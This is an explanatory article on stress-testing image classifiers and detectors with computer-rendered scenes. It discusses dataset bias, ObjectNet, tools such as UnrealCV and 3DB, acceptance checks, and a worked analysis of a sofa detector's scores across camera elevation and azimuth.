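# Testing image classifiers with computer-generated scenes: viewpoint, colour and the limits of exhaustive search

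## What a rendered test is and what photographs cannot show

A rendered test evaluates a computer vision model on images generated by a graphics program instead of photographs. The tester describes a three-dimensional scene made up of an object, its surfaces, the lights and a camera. Rendering turns this description into an image, which the model then labels. A scene variable is any quantity the tester can set in the description, such as camera height, object colour or lamp strength. The tester can change one scene variable, keep the rest fixed and see how the model's output responds. Developers normally train and score vision models on photographs, which seldom allow this kind of control.

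### How classifiers and detectors learn, and how developers score them

A classifier assigns one label to a whole image. Its developers usually train it on a natural dataset, meaning a collection of photographs, that people have labelled. The best known is ImageNet, whose standard version has 1,000 object classes. For each photograph, the classifier computes a number between 0 and 1 for every label, called the label probability, and these numbers add up to 1. If the photograph shows a teapot and the probability for "teapot" is 0.2, the training procedure adjusts the model's internal parameters slightly to raise it, then moves on to the next photograph, repeating this millions of times. These probabilities can be misleading, since a model can assign 0.95 to a wrong label.

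Developers score the finished classifier on photographs kept out of training. The usual score, top-1 accuracy, is the share of photographs for which the model's most probable label is correct. Many newer models learn from images paired with text and need no fixed list of labels. *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs* (2025) describes how such a model performs zero-shot classification. It turns the image into one list of numbers and the text for each class into another, then picks the class whose list is closest to the image's. The same paper reports that recent models score 83–85% on ImageNet's original validation photographs and 91–93% on a cleaner version of the set, so a good part of what looks like model error may come from the test set. Rendered images avoid this problem because the tester put the object in the scene and knows what it is.

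A detector draws boxes around the objects in an image and labels each box. Yuille and Liu (2018) write in *Deep Nets* that a classifier's typical input is one foreground object with a little background, while a detector has to handle one or more objects in a much larger scene. The detectors they describe first propose possible positions and sizes for objects, then classify each proposal. A box counts as right if its label is right and it overlaps the true box closely enough. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Benchmarks set the required overlap in different ways; *DINOv3* (2025), a paper on a large general-purpose image model, averages a detector's score over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

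Average precision (AP) rolls two things into one score from 0 to 1: how many of the objects the detector finds, and how many of its boxes are right. Suppose a test set contains four sofas. The detector attaches a confidence to every box, and the scorer goes through the boxes from the most confident down. The first box is right, the second is wrong, the third and fourth are right, and the detector never finds the last sofa. At the moment each sofa turns up, the share of right boxes so far is 1/1, then 2/3, then 3/4, and the missed sofa contributes 0. The mean over the four sofas is

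$$\text{AP} = \frac{1 + 0.67 + 0.75 + 0}{4} \approx 0.60.$$

Benchmarks smooth this calculation differently. Under all the usual versions, an AP of 1 means that the detector found every object and ranked every correct box above every incorrect one.

### What a collection of photographs hides

People photograph things in habitual ways. *Objaverse* (2022), a paper on a large library of 3D objects, points out that few people would crouch on the floor behind a television to take its picture. Torralba and Efros call this capture bias in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (2011). For example, an image search for "mug" returned almost nothing but mugs with the handle on the right. They distinguish this from selection bias, where the people assembling a dataset favour certain kinds of picture, such as street scenes or the results of a keyword search.

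To show how strong such biases are, Torralba and Efros trained a classifier to guess which of twelve datasets an image came from. It was right 39% of the time, against 8% for chance. When the images were cropped to show only cars and there were five datasets to choose from, it was right 61% of the time, against 20% for chance. One dataset tended to show cars from the side, and another had many racing cars. They also trained car classifiers on one dataset and tested them on others, and average AP fell from 0.53 on the home dataset to 0.28 elsewhere. These classifiers predate deep networks, so the numbers are out of date. But seven years later, Yuille and Liu thought that bigger datasets and deep networks had reduced the problem without removing it.

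Bias of this sort hides failures in two ways, and it seems worth keeping them apart.

One reason photographs can fail to reveal a classifier's weaknesses is that some scenes are rare. If 2% of the chair photographs in a test set show the chair from above, and a classifier gets all of these wrong but 90% of the others right, its overall score is 88.2%. Nobody could tell from that score that the classifier fails on every chair seen from above. If the test set held no such photographs, the failure would not affect the score at all. Yuille and Liu give the example of a baby sitting in the road, a rare but important event that datasets for self-driving cars almost never contain.

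The features of a photograph also vary together. Somebody who photographs a chair from above is probably standing close to it. The floor fills the background, the ceiling lamp lights the seat, and part of the chair may fall outside the frame. If accuracy on these photographs is 50%, the cause might be the height of the camera, the floor, the light, the cropping, or the sort of chair that people photograph in this way. Collecting more photographs of the same kind does not separate these explanations. A statistician could try to adjust for the other features, but only if somebody had recorded them all and the data included combinations that people rarely photograph.

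### One chair from two heights

Some notation makes the alternative precise. Let $z$ be an object, for instance a 3D model of one particular chair. Let $s$ be the scene settings, a list with one value for each scene variable: camera elevation (the camera's angle above the object), azimuth (its angle around the object), distance, object colour, light and so on. The renderer $g$ produces an image from the two,

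$$x = g(z, s),$$

and the model $f$ labels it. For a classifier, $f_{\text{chair}}(x)$ is the label probability for "chair".

Now take one chair and split the settings into the elevation $e$ and everything else, $r$. Render the chair once with the camera 10° above the horizontal and once at 60°, with the same $r$, and compare:

$$\Delta = f_{\text{chair}}(g(z, (10^\circ, r))) - f_{\text{chair}}(g(z, (60^\circ, r))).$$

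Suppose the two probabilities are 0.92 and 0.31 (invented numbers), so $\Delta = 0.61$. The chair, its colour, the lamp and the room are the same in both renders. If the renderer and the classifier are deterministic, only the change in elevation can have caused the drop.

However, this result applies only to this chair under these other settings, and a red chair or a darker room might give a different $\Delta$. The pair of images shows that raising the camera caused the drop, but raising the camera changes several things in the image at once. From above, the seat hides the legs, and the floor replaces the wall behind the chair. To find out whether the hidden legs or the floor caused the drop, the tester can render both heights again in front of a plain backdrop and see how much of the drop remains. With photographs, that follow-up would usually require collecting new images.

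### Control without rendering

Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019), in *ObjectNet*, tried to get this kind of control with real photographs. They paid workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to photograph household objects in their own homes. A phone app randomly assigned each worker a room (kitchen, living room, bedroom or washroom), a camera angle (from the top, at 45 degrees or from the side) and one of 50 rotations for the object. The random assignment breaks the habits described above. The app showed the rotation as a box drawn over the camera view, and the worker lined the object up with it. Nearly 6,000 workers sent in 95,824 images, and the team kept 50,000 of them, covering 313 classes.

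The team then tested six classifiers trained on ImageNet, from AlexNet (2012) to PNASNet-5L (2018), on the 113 classes that the two datasets share. All six scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet than on the same classes in ImageNet. In a preliminary check, seven human annotators got about 95% right.

The overall drop is well supported, but how much of it comes from each of the three controls is less certain. For one classifier, ResNet-152, Barbu and colleagues report gaps between the best and worst settings of 15 points for background, 20 for rotation and 15 for viewpoint. However, they ranked the settings separately within each class before averaging, and the best of several noisy numbers is higher than the worst even when the settings make no difference. A rough calculation suggests that noise could account for much of the background and viewpoint gaps. *Complementary datasets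 to COCO for object detection* (2022) reports 18,574 images in the shared classes, which is about 41 per class and room and 55 per class and camera angle. At ResNet-152's overall accuracy of 29%, sampling noise alone would produce a gap of about 15 points between the best and worst of four rooms and about 10 between the best and worst of three angles, though somewhat less in practice because some classes are much easier than others.

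The overall drop has also drawn criticism. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) objects that Barbu and colleagues applied classifiers, which they called "object detectors", to cluttered scenes with several objects, where a classifier may label the wrong one. Cropping each image to the object recovers part of the loss, but *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) estimates that it recovers around 30 points at best, which would leave a gap of at least 15.

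ObjectNet scores have risen a lot since then. *DINOv3* reports results for classifiers that add a final layer, trained on ImageNet, to a large pretrained image model. The best three score 79–80% on ObjectNet and 88–89% on ImageNet's validation set. *Perception Encoder* (2025) reports that its largest model, in zero-shot classification, scores 88.2% on ObjectNet and 85.4% on ImageNet. These two figures aren't directly comparable, because the ObjectNet figure covers only the classes the two datasets share. Still, ObjectNet no longer supports the claim that the accuracy of strong classifiers collapses when a household object is turned on its side. It remains useful here as the most thorough attempt to control photographed scenes the way a renderer controls generated ones.

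ObjectNet also shows the limits of photography. Workers could not photograph objects that were dangerous, fixed in place or too heavy to turn, such as beds. They matched the requested rotation only to within about 20 degrees. Barbu and colleagues did not control lighting, and they acknowledge that some classes still tend to come in particular colours. The most important limit for tracing causes is that the dataset does not show the same object in every setting. A chair photographed from above and one photographed from the side are generally different chairs in different homes, so researchers can use ObjectNet to compare averages over many objects but cannot hold $z$ fixed.

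An easier way to control a test is to distort existing photographs. The content stays fixed because each distorted image can be compared with its original. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) applied nine categories of common edits, including JPEG compression and changes of brightness and contrast, to the inputs of six large general-purpose models from OpenAI and Meta. They found that the models were generally not robust. The edits changed the lists of numbers that the models compute from images, and classifiers that rely on those numbers lost accuracy.

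Distortion tests start from real photographs, so they have the advantage of needing no 3D models. They are good at imitating what happens to an image after the camera has taken it, but the viewpoint, the colour of each object and the direction of light are already fixed by then. Editing software can darken a whole picture, but it cannot reproduce the effect of moving a lamp, because the new shadows and highlights would depend on shapes that the photograph does not record. Similarly, changing the contrast cannot reveal the back of a chair.

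### From training data to diagnosis

Rendered images entered computer vision mainly as training data. The renderer sets the positions of the camera and object, so every image comes with exact annotations that would be slow or impossible to make by hand. *Render for CNN* (Su, Qi and colleagues, 2015) used such images to train a network to estimate viewpoint, a task for which annotated photographs were scarce, and the network beat earlier methods on a benchmark of photographs. Some earlier work used rendering for testing instead, such as a 2007 system that evaluated surveillance software in virtual worlds. Around 2015 and 2016, researchers began using the same tools to find where models trained on photographs fail. *UnrealCV* (Qiu and Yuille, 2016) introduced a plugin that lets an outside program control the camera, lights and materials in worlds made with Unreal Engine 4, a video game engine.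 Qiu and Yuille pointed the camera at a sofa from different positions and ran a detector trained on photographs from the PASCAL VOC dataset. The detector's average precision ranged from 0.1 to 1.0 depending on the camera's position.

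## Choosing the variables and building the scenes

Qiu and Yuille had to choose an object to test, in their case a sofa, decide what to vary and how far, and keep the rest of the room unchanged. Every rendered test starts with this preparation. Mistakes at this stage are hard to spot later, because a badly built scene and a weak model both produce wrong labels.

### Objects, variables and ranges

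The tester first needs 3D models of things that the classifier has a label for. For *MAPS*, Galella, Wehrheim and colleagues (2026) manually searched Sketchfab, an online library of 3D models, for photorealistic examples of each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They excluded AI-generated models and those with restrictive licences, and cut away display stands and other scenery. The resulting collection has 2,618 meshes (3D surfaces made of connected polygons) in 560 classes. It covers more than 80% of ImageNet's classes of furniture, vehicles and musical instruments but only 5 of its 118 dog breeds, so results from it apply mainly to man-made things.

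Galella and colleagues also centred every object at the same point and rescaled it so that its farthest point lay 0.5 units from that centre. Without this step, a strawberry and a truck would fill different amounts of the image at a camera distance of 3. The drawback is that long, thin objects look small.

Galella and colleagues chose nine variables: the camera's azimuth, elevation, distance and roll; the light's azimuth, elevation and power; and the hue and saturation of a plain background. They kept each object's surface and position fixed and always used a single directional light.

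Each variable then needs a range, and the usual rule is that a person should still give the same label anywhere within it. If $c$ is the correct class of object $z$, the allowed settings are

$$A(z) = \{\, s : \text{people label } g(z, s) \text{ as } c \,\}.$$

In practice, testers set a minimum and a maximum for each variable separately, which assumes that $A(z)$ is a box, though it usually isn't. For example, people may recognise a chair from far away in bright light, and from close up in dim light, but not from far away in dim light. The places to check are therefore the corners of the box, where several variables take extreme values together.

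The ranges in *MAPS* may produce some scenes that people can't recognise. Camera distance runs from 1 to 8, and light power from 0.1 to 1. By a rough calculation, a ball that just fills a 224-pixel-wide image at distance 1 is about 24 pixels wide at distance 8. Most people could probably still name a soccer ball at that size, but they might not recognise a measuring cup in weak light. Galella and colleagues say they want to compare how sensitive models are to each variable, not to measure how robust a model would be in deployment. A few unrecognisable scenes do limited harm to that comparison, since every model gets the same images, but they would do more to weaken a claim that a model fails on scenes people find easy.

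The most direct way to check that people can recognise the object is to show them a sample of renders, including plenty from the corners, without telling them the label. If they name all of 60 randomly chosen corner scenes correctly, the true share of unrecognisable corner scenes is probably below 5% (the 95% upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of scenes). Qiu and Yuille state that people easily detect their sofa from every viewpoint. They describe no such test, though few readers would dispute the claim for a sofa in a well-lit room.

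### Values, distributions and everything else

Within each range, the tester picks either a fixed list of values or a distribution to draw from, and the choice affects the score. Suppose a classifier gets 90% of images right when the camera is less than 60° above the horizontal and 30% when it is higher (invented numbers). Drawing the elevation evenly between 0° and 90° puts a third of the images above 60°, so the classifier scores 70%. Drawing camera positions evenly over the surface of a hemisphere puts only 13% of the images above 60°, because the hemisphere narrows towards the top, and the same classifier scores 82%. Either choice is defensible, but readers can't interpret an "average accuracy over viewpoints" without knowing which one the tester used.

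The tester also has to decide whether to change variables one at a time or together. *PUG* (2023), which introduced several sets of images rendered with Unreal Engine 5, uses both designs. Its ImageNet set changes one variable at a time: 64 backgrounds, 7 sizes, 9 textures, 7 light levels, 18 camera orientations and 18 object orientations. The set therefore needs only 122 images per object, roughly the sum of these numbers rather than their product, but it cannot reveal a failure that occurs only when two variables change together. Its animal set covers every combination of a shorter list. Galella and colleagues drew 5,000 scenes per object by Latin hypercube sampling, which divides the range of every variable into 5,000 slices and uses each slice exactly once. This prevents the gaps that random draws could leave in a range.

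Everything else should stay fixed, including settings the software changes on its own. Unreal Engine, for instance, can adjust exposure automatically, as a phone camera does, so turning the camera towards a dark corner may brighten the sofa. Some renderers trace light along random paths, which leaves a little noise in each image, so the tester should use the same random seed throughout.

### How UnrealCV and 3DB run a test

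Qiu and Yuille's plugin, UnrealCV, consists of a server and a client. Developers compile the server into a game or other 3D world, where it starts when the world does and waits for commands. The tester's program sends those commands as plain text through the client, a small library for Python or MATLAB. Commands that begin with `vget` fetch information, and those that begin with `vset` change the scene. An address comes next. For example, `vset /camera/0/location` followed by three coordinates moves the first camera, and a similar address sets the intensity of a named lamp.

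Qiu and Yuille used a furnished living room that Epic Games, the engine's maker, had released as a demonstration. For each camera position, the program goes through the same loop:

1. Set the camera's location, then its rotation so that it points at the sofa.
2. Fetch the rendered image.
3. Fetch the object mask, a second picture that marks which pixels belong to which object.
4. Draw the smallest rectangle around the sofa's pixels, which gives the true box.
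5. Run the detector on the rendered image and compare its boxes with the true one.

The true box therefore stays accurate even when the tester moves the furniture.

Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2021), in *3DB*, combined the whole procedure in one program built on Blender, a free 3D graphics package. The workflow has five steps. The user collects 3D objects and environments, then defines the search space by choosing what may change. A search policy, such as a grid, determines which scenes the program renders. The user then loads the classifier or detector and, after the run, explores the logged results in a dashboard that can show accuracy as a heat map over any two variables.

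In 3DB, an operation that changes the scene is called a "control", and the program comes with more than ten. Rendered controls, such as rotating the object or moving the camera, act on the 3D scene before the image is rendered, so shadows and reflections change too. Post-processor controls alter the finished image, as the distortion tests described earlier do. Users can also write their own control as a function that takes the current scene and parameter values and returns the changed scene. For example, Leclerc and colleagues wrote one that pours liquid into a mug.

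Speed varies considerably between set-ups. With a detailed background, 3DB took about 15 seconds per image, and Leclerc and colleagues had to spread the work over many processors to reach around 100 images per second. *PUG* reports about one second per 512-by-512 image on a single graphics processor.

### Tools in use in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use both Unreal Engine and Blender for this work. The code repository for Qiu and Yuille's plugin was updated in September 2025, and its main branch is now numbered 5.2, presumably after the engine version. *UnrealZoo* builds on the plugin, makes rendering and communication more efficient, and adds over 100 worlds. Its developers designed these worlds for research on agents that move around and act, so anyone testing classifiers would have to adapt them.

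Recent Blender projects tend to build their own scenes for a particular purpose. *BYO-Eval* (2025) renders chess and poker scenes to test multimodal language models, which take images and text as input. *MAPS* runs on Blender 4.5.3 and renders new images on request, whereas *PUG*'s ImageNet set is a fixed collection of images. *MAPS* looks like the easiest starting point for testing an ImageNet classifier now, because its objects already have ImageNet labels. It does not yet let users change surface textures or add other objects around or in front of the main one. *SynDORBench* (2026) tests something narrower, how well vision-language models cope with poor visibility, and varies distance, viewpoint and four times of day from morning to midnight.

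Procedural generators use rules and random numbers to build as many different scenes as the user wants. *SynGallery* (2026) generates scenes containing real paintings, varying the frames, textures, lighting and camera views, to train models that recognise individual artworks. Cutting the five camera views to a single frontal one lowered the score almost to that of training on real photographs alone, while random textures, frames and lighting added only modest gains. These are training results for flat objects, so they are weak evidence about what a test should vary. In testing, changing one number in the rules may rearrange the whole room. A tester can avoid this by saving a generated scene and then moving only the camera or the lamp.

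### The acceptance check

Before any stress test, the model should recognise the object in an easy view, with the whole object in the frame, a familiar angle, even light and a plain background. Leclerc and colleagues did this for ResNet-18, the ImageNet classifier they used throughout. They rendered 3D models from 16 classes in simple poses on white and compared the accuracy with that on ImageNet's validation photographs of the same class. Eight of the classes came out as follows:

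| Class | Rendered, easy view (%) | ImageNet photographs (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lemon | 100.0 | 76.0 | +24.0 |
| Baseball | 100.0 | 66.0 | +34.0 |
| Banana | 96.8 | 82.0 | +14.8 |
| Golf ball | 95.0 | 82.0 | +13.0 |
| Hammer | 65.6 | 54.0 | +11.6 |
| Drill | 63.3 | 40.0 | +23.3 |
| Bowl | 17.5 | 84.0 | −66.5 |
| Mug | 13.4 | 42.0 | −28.6 |

ImageNet has only 50 validation photographs per class, so the photograph scores have a standard error of 5 to 7 points. Chance might explain the hammer's gap, but not the gaps for the lemon, bowl or mug.

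A rendered score above the photograph score is roughly as expected, since the photographs include clutter, odd angles and some wrong labels. The mug and the bowl are more worrying. Leclerc and colleagues describe their models as "correctly classified at a reasonable rate", which fits the lemon but hardly the mug, which ResNet-18 misclassifies six times out of seven in an easy view. The shape may be unusual for its class, the surface may look wrong, or the classifier may rely on a table or kitchen that the white background removes. The classifier's output may also be "cup", a separate ImageNet label, in which case the scoring is too strict and the 3D model is fine. Looking at the wrong labels would help to distinguish these explanations.

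These gaps distort later results. If turning an object upside down halved the classifier's accuracy on every class, the lemon would drop from 100% to 50%, a loss of 50 points, and the mug from 13.4% to 6.7%, a loss of under 7. A chart of losses would make the mug look robust only because its accuracy was low to begin with. A chart of raw accuracy on upside-down objects would make rotation look more harmful to the mug than it is, because most of the mug's failures have nothing to do with rotation. The lemon has a milder problem, which is that its accuracy stays at 100% when a change makes the classifier less sure without changing its answer, so it helps to record the label probability as well.

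One common remedy is to keep only the scenes that the model classified correctly in the easy view. This removes the worst of the problem but creates a small bias, since accuracy on these scenes starts at 100% and can only fall. The model would misclassify some of them after any change, even a one-degree turn of the camera, so measuring the accuracy lost to such a harmless change gives a baseline. The alternative is to drop every object whose accuracy in easy views is below a threshold, say 80%, chosen before the stress test. A tester who does this should report how many objects were dropped, because the remaining objects are the ones the model classifies more accurately.

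*PUG*'s results show why the easy-view score should be reported alongside the others. ResNet-50 scored 81.5% on ImageNet's photographs but 35.7% on the rendered set when only the object's size changed, and its scores for the other variables were similar or lower. The main results table compares these scores with accuracy on photographs, not with accuracy on an unchanged render. When every variable seems to reduce accuracy greatly, part of the drop was probably already present in the unchanged render.

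Galella and colleagues used a looser check, which a mesh passes if a classifier recognises it in at least one scene. An automatic search rendered six scenes at a time, scored them by the probability of the correct class and moved towards the better ones. ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, a newer design, each recognised 99.5% of the meshes at least once. All three classifiers tested failed on the same five meshes, mostly long objects such as a bullet train, but ViT-B/16 recognised all five once the camera could come closer. These results rule out broken meshes, but they are much weaker evidence about ordinary views, because a single success is enough and the search could try up to 6,000 scenes per mesh. It usually needed far fewer, with a median for ViT-B/16 of seven rounds, or about 42 images.

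### Images from diffusion models

3D models are scarce for many classes, such as the dog breeds in *MAPS*. A diffusion model doesn't need them. It generates an image from a written description by starting with random noise and removing it step by step. *ImageNet-D* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) used a diffusion model, Stable Diffusion, with prompts such as "A backpack in the wheat field". It combined 113 object classes with 468 backgrounds, 47 textures and 32 materials, a variety that would take a great deal of work to build in Blender.

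Most of the images were easy. CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on images paired with text, classified 94–96% of them correctly, compared with 75% of ImageNet photographs. Zhang and colleagues therefore kept only images that four chosen models all misclassified, then had people check them. ResNet-101, which was not one of the four, classified 68% of ImageNet photographs correctly but only 13% of the final 4,835 images. Because these images were selected for difficulty, this result does not measure how often classifiers fail on unusual backgrounds.

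The larger problem for diagnosis is that a prompt gives the tester too little control over the image. "A backpack in the wheat field" does not specify which backpack, from what angle or in what light, and changing "wheat field" to "kitchen" can change all of these. In the notation used earlier, the tester cannot hold $z$ fixed or set one element of $s$. *PUG* adds that generators often ignore part of the prompt.

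When that part is the object, the image gets a wrong label, and keeping only failures makes this worse. A model that correctly says "bucket" about a picture labelled "mug" counts as having failed. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured the effect on ImageNet's validation photographs, whose labels people have since rechecked. If $\pi$ is the share of wrong labels in the whole set, $f$ the share of images that survive the filter and $c$ the share of wrongly labelled images that survive, then the share of wrong labels among the survivors is

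$$\theta = \frac{\pi c}{f}.$$

The ImageNet-D rule, which keeps an image only if all four models fail on it, kept 10.8% of the photographs. Wrong labels made up 11.1% of the whole set and 41.4% of the photographs kept. The rule therefore kept about 40% of the mislabelled photographs ($c$), but only about 7% of the correctly labelled ones. Guo points out that this does not measure the released ImageNet-D, which contains different images that people also checked. Zhang and colleagues used 679 workers for that check, with 91% agreement.

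The same arithmetic applies to rendering. A render's label is correct by construction in that the mug is in the scene, but the mug may be too dark or too far away for anyone to see. If a tester collects only failures, such scenes accumulate among them, which is another reason to check the corners of the ranges first.

*CNS-Bench* (2025) makes tests with diffusion images more controlled. It generates a series of images from the same random seed while gradually increasing one change, such as snow or cartoon style. It also uses human labels to evaluate automatic filters that remove images in which the class has disappeared. The shared seed probably keeps the object similar across images, but does not guarantee that it stays the same. Rendering still seems better for testing the effects of camera angle or lamp position.

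### Plain or realistic backgrounds

A plain background makes failures easier to trace, as in the example of the chair seen from two heights. But few photographs have one, so a classifier may respond to the test images in ways that would not matter in practice. Plain backgrounds are not entirely neutral either, since in *MAPS* the saturation of the background colour affected the classifiers more than any lighting variable did.

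For realistic backgrounds, Leclerc and colleagues used 408 panoramas that record the light arriving from every direction. ResNet-18's average accuracy was five times as high with the "factory yard" panorama as with "gray pier". Because the panorama also lights the object, this difference could come from the background, the lighting or both. A tester could separate the two effects by lighting the object with one panorama and showing another behind it.

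They also rendered a coffee mug in all 408. Accuracy was highest against skies, fields and mountains and lowest in indoor and city scenes, where one would expect to find mugs. Leclerc and colleagues suggest that clutter is the cause, and accuracy did fall as the number of edges in the background rose. But if this is the mug from the acceptance check, clutter cannot be the only cause, because ResNet-18 recognised that mug only 13.4% of the time on plain white.

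Using a single realistic background is risky because its effect can depend on the other settings. ResNet-18 was generally very accurate on an orange at double zoom, but it failed at that zoom in one well-lit mountain landscape. A reasonable compromise is to trace causes on a plain background and then repeat the important comparisons on several realistic ones.

The living room in UnrealCV is more fully realistic, with real depth and other furniture around the sofa, but the background changes as the camera circles the sofa.

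## Running a grid over viewpoint: the sofa test

A grid test renders every combination of a fixed list of values for each scene variable. Qiu and Yuille chose five azimuths for their sofa, from 90° to 270° in steps of 45°, and three elevations (0°, 30° and 60°). They ran the loop described earlier at each of the 15 combinations, with the camera at distances from 200 to 290 cm. They computed one AP score per combination, so each score covers a range of distances.

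Qiu and Yuille used the detector described in *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015). Like the detectors described earlier, it proposes boxes and then classifies them. It considers three sizes and three shapes of box at every position in the image and keeps the few hundred most likely to contain an object. The version in the sofa test was trained on PASCAL VOC, which covers 20 classes of object, including sofas.

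### The scores

| Elevation | Azimuth 90° | 135° | 180° | 225° | 270° | Row mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | not visible | 0.713 | 0.769 | 0.930 | 0.319 | 0.683 |
| 30° | 0.900 | 1.000 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.710 | 0.840 |
| 60° | 0.255 | 0.100 | 0.148 | 0.296 | 0.649 | 0.290 |

The mean of the 14 scores is 0.60, which is within the range that Ren and colleagues report for sofas on PASCAL's test photographs. Their AP runs from 0.57 to 0.74, depending on which years' photographs they trained and tested on. The two kinds of score aren't strictly comparable, because most PASCAL photographs contain no sofa and so give the detector more chances to mistake something else for one. Still, a tester who saw only the mean would probably conclude that the detector handles this sofa about as well as it handles sofas in photographs.

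Across the rows, the detector does best at 30° and worst by far at 60°. If Qiu and Yuille measured distance to the middle of the sofa, the camera at 30° is roughly 100 to 145 cm above that point, about where a standing adult would hold it. At 0° it is level with the sofa, as if the photographer were crouching. At 60° it is roughly 173 to 251 cm above the sofa's middle, which in many living rooms would put it near the ceiling or above it.

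The largest drop between neighbouring cells is at azimuth 135°, where the score falls from 1.000 to 0.100 as the camera rises from 30° to 60°.

The column means differ less, from 0.50 at azimuth 180° to 0.74 at 225°. Azimuth 90° has no score at elevation 0°, so a fair comparison with it can use only the two upper rows. Azimuth 270° has the highest mean of the five on those two rows, at 0.68, but the second lowest of the four complete columns on all three rows, at 0.56. The ranking changes so much when one row is dropped that column means seem to be a poor summary of this table.

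### When the effect of one angle depends on the other

Raising the camera from 0° to 60° lowers the score by 0.61 at azimuth 135°, by 0.62 at 180° and by 0.63 at 225°. At 270° the same change raises it by 0.33. This is an interaction, meaning the effect of one scene variable depends on the value of another. As a result, 270° is the worst direction at elevation 0° and the best at 60°.

An interaction like this would mislead anyone who varied one angle at a time. Suppose the tester starts at azimuth 225° and elevation 0°, where the score is 0.930. Changing only the elevation to 60° gives 0.296, a loss of 0.634. Changing only the azimuth to 270° gives 0.319, a loss of 0.611. If the two effects simply added up, the score with both changes would be

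$$0.930 - 0.634 - 0.611 = -0.315.$$

AP cannot fall below 0, so the tester would expect the detector to fail completely there, but the actual score is 0.649. The same sum works well for the other two azimuths at elevation 60°. It predicts 0.079 at 135° and 0.135 at 180°, and the actual scores are 0.100 and 0.148. The tester could not tell from the one-at-a-time results that the method works for two directions and fails badly for the third.

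The 12 cells in the four complete columns give a rough estimate of how much elevation and azimuth interact. If each score is predicted by adding a row effect and a column effect to the overall mean, elevation accounts for about 53% of the variation between cells and azimuth for about 9%. The remaining 38% is interaction mixed with any noise in the scores, and the two can't be separated because each cell has only one score.

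Qiu and Yuille do not explain the reversal at 270°. Perhaps an armrest or another piece of furniture hides much of the sofa from that side when the camera is low, and raising the camera reveals the seat. The room evidently blocks some views, since the sofa is not visible at all from azimuth 90° at elevation 0°. A tester could check this explanation by removing the other furniture, rendering the sofa again and comparing the number of sofa pixels in the two object masks. If the sofa has far more pixels in the emptied room, obstruction may explain the low score at 270° better than the viewing angle does.

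### How far to trust a single cell

Qiu and Yuille do not report how many images went into each cell, and they give no uncertainty for the scores. Their range of distances would fit ten positions 10 cm apart, so suppose there were ten images per cell. Suppose too, as a simplification, that AP is just the share $p$ of images in which the detector finds the sofa. With $n$ independent images, the standard error of that share is

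$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

or about 0.15 when $p = 0.6$ and $n = 10$. A common 95% interval (the Wilson interval, which behaves better than ±2 standard errors near 0 and 1) runs from 0.02 to 0.40 for one success in ten and from 0.72 to 1 for ten in ten. The fall from 1.000 to 0.100 at azimuth 135° is therefore much too large to be noise. The difference between 0.713 and 0.769 at elevation 0° could easily be.

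The rise at azimuth 270° would not be convincing by itself, since it is 0.33 with a standard error of about 0.21. The interaction is on firmer ground. Subtracting the change at 225° from the change at 270° gives

$$0.330 - (-0.634) = 0.964,$$

with a standard error of about 0.27. This probably overstates the effect somewhat, because 270° stands out only after looking at the whole table, but it seems unlikely that noise alone produced it.

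A deterministic renderer and detector would give the same 14 scores on every run, so the uncertainty here comes from the choice of images. The tester might equally well have rendered others, with the camera a little to the left, for example. Ten images taken along one line of sight are nearly copies of each other, so they contain less information than ten independent images would, and the true intervals are probably wider than the ones above.

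AP also depends on false detections, so it is not simply the share of sofas found. If a detector boxed every sofa correctly in ten images but also labelled an armchair as a sofa in each one, with more confidence, AP would fall to between 0.33 and 0.5, depending on how the scorer smooths it. An UnrealCV tutorial on running Faster R-CNN in the same room reports a similar error, with the detector consistently labelling photos as TV monitors. That mistake would not affect the score for sofas, but it makes false sofa boxes plausible. Publishing the share of sofas found and the number of false boxes next to each AP would show which kind of error causes a low score.

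### One sofa, one room and one detector

Rendering more images of the same sofa would narrow these intervals but wouldn't show whether the pattern holds for other sofas. An unusual backrest or dark fabric might explain some of it. The changing background may also affect the scores. If the camera directly faces the sofa's front or back at azimuth 180°, then 90° and 270° are mirror-image views. With a symmetrical sofa in neutral surroundings, they should score about the same, but at elevation 60° they score 0.255 and 0.649. Noise could explain some of that gap, and the rest would have to come from the room, the light or an asymmetry in the sofa.

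The sofa test also used a detector, and a classifier might perform differently on views from above. It might do better, because it doesn't have to draw a box around the sofa, or worse, because it might label the coffee table instead. The results are a reason to check classifiers for sensitivity to viewpoint, but they don't measure how sensitive classifiers are.

Qiu and Yuille report no measured human score, so the table cannot show the size of the gap between the detector and people in any cell.

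### Training bias as an explanation

Qiu and Yuille suggest that the pattern is "perhaps" due to biases in the training photographs, which would make the detector favour certain viewpoints. They did not test this.

Checking whether the training data lacked certain viewpoints requires knowing which photographs the detector learnt from. According to the 2016 paper, the training set was PASCAL. Yuille and Liu later reprinted the table but described the model as a network trained to detect sofas on ImageNet. Their shorter 2019 version, The Gradient's *Limitations of Deep Learning for Vision, and How We Might Fix Them*, repeats the mistake. The confusion may come from the usual training procedure, in which Ren and colleagues started with layers already trained to classify ImageNet photographs and then trained the detector on PASCAL. The detector learnt to draw boxes around sofas from PASCAL, so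 that is the natural place to start looking for missing viewpoints.

Xiang, Mottaghi and Savarese (2014), in *Beyond PASCAL*, had annotators fit 3D models to the objects in PASCAL's 2012 training and validation photographs, which gave the camera's azimuth, elevation and distance for each object. Very few of the photographs show a sofa from behind, since most sofas stand against a wall. Redondo-Cabrera, López-Sastre and colleagues (2016), in *Pose Estimation Errors, the Ultimate Diagnosis*, sorted the same annotations into eight directions and found a bias towards frontal views in the combined training and test photographs.

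*What is Holding Back Convnets for Detection?* (Pepik, Benenson and colleagues, 2015) provides the best evidence on elevation. It reports tests of R-CNN, a predecessor of Faster R-CNN, on PASCAL photographs grouped by camera angle. All the versions tested did well near 0°, where most of the training examples were, and failed on the rare views from directly above or below. The low scores at 60° in the sofa test agree with this. The high scores at 30° also fit if people usually stand when they photograph sofas, but this is a guess because the published elevation counts pool all the object classes.

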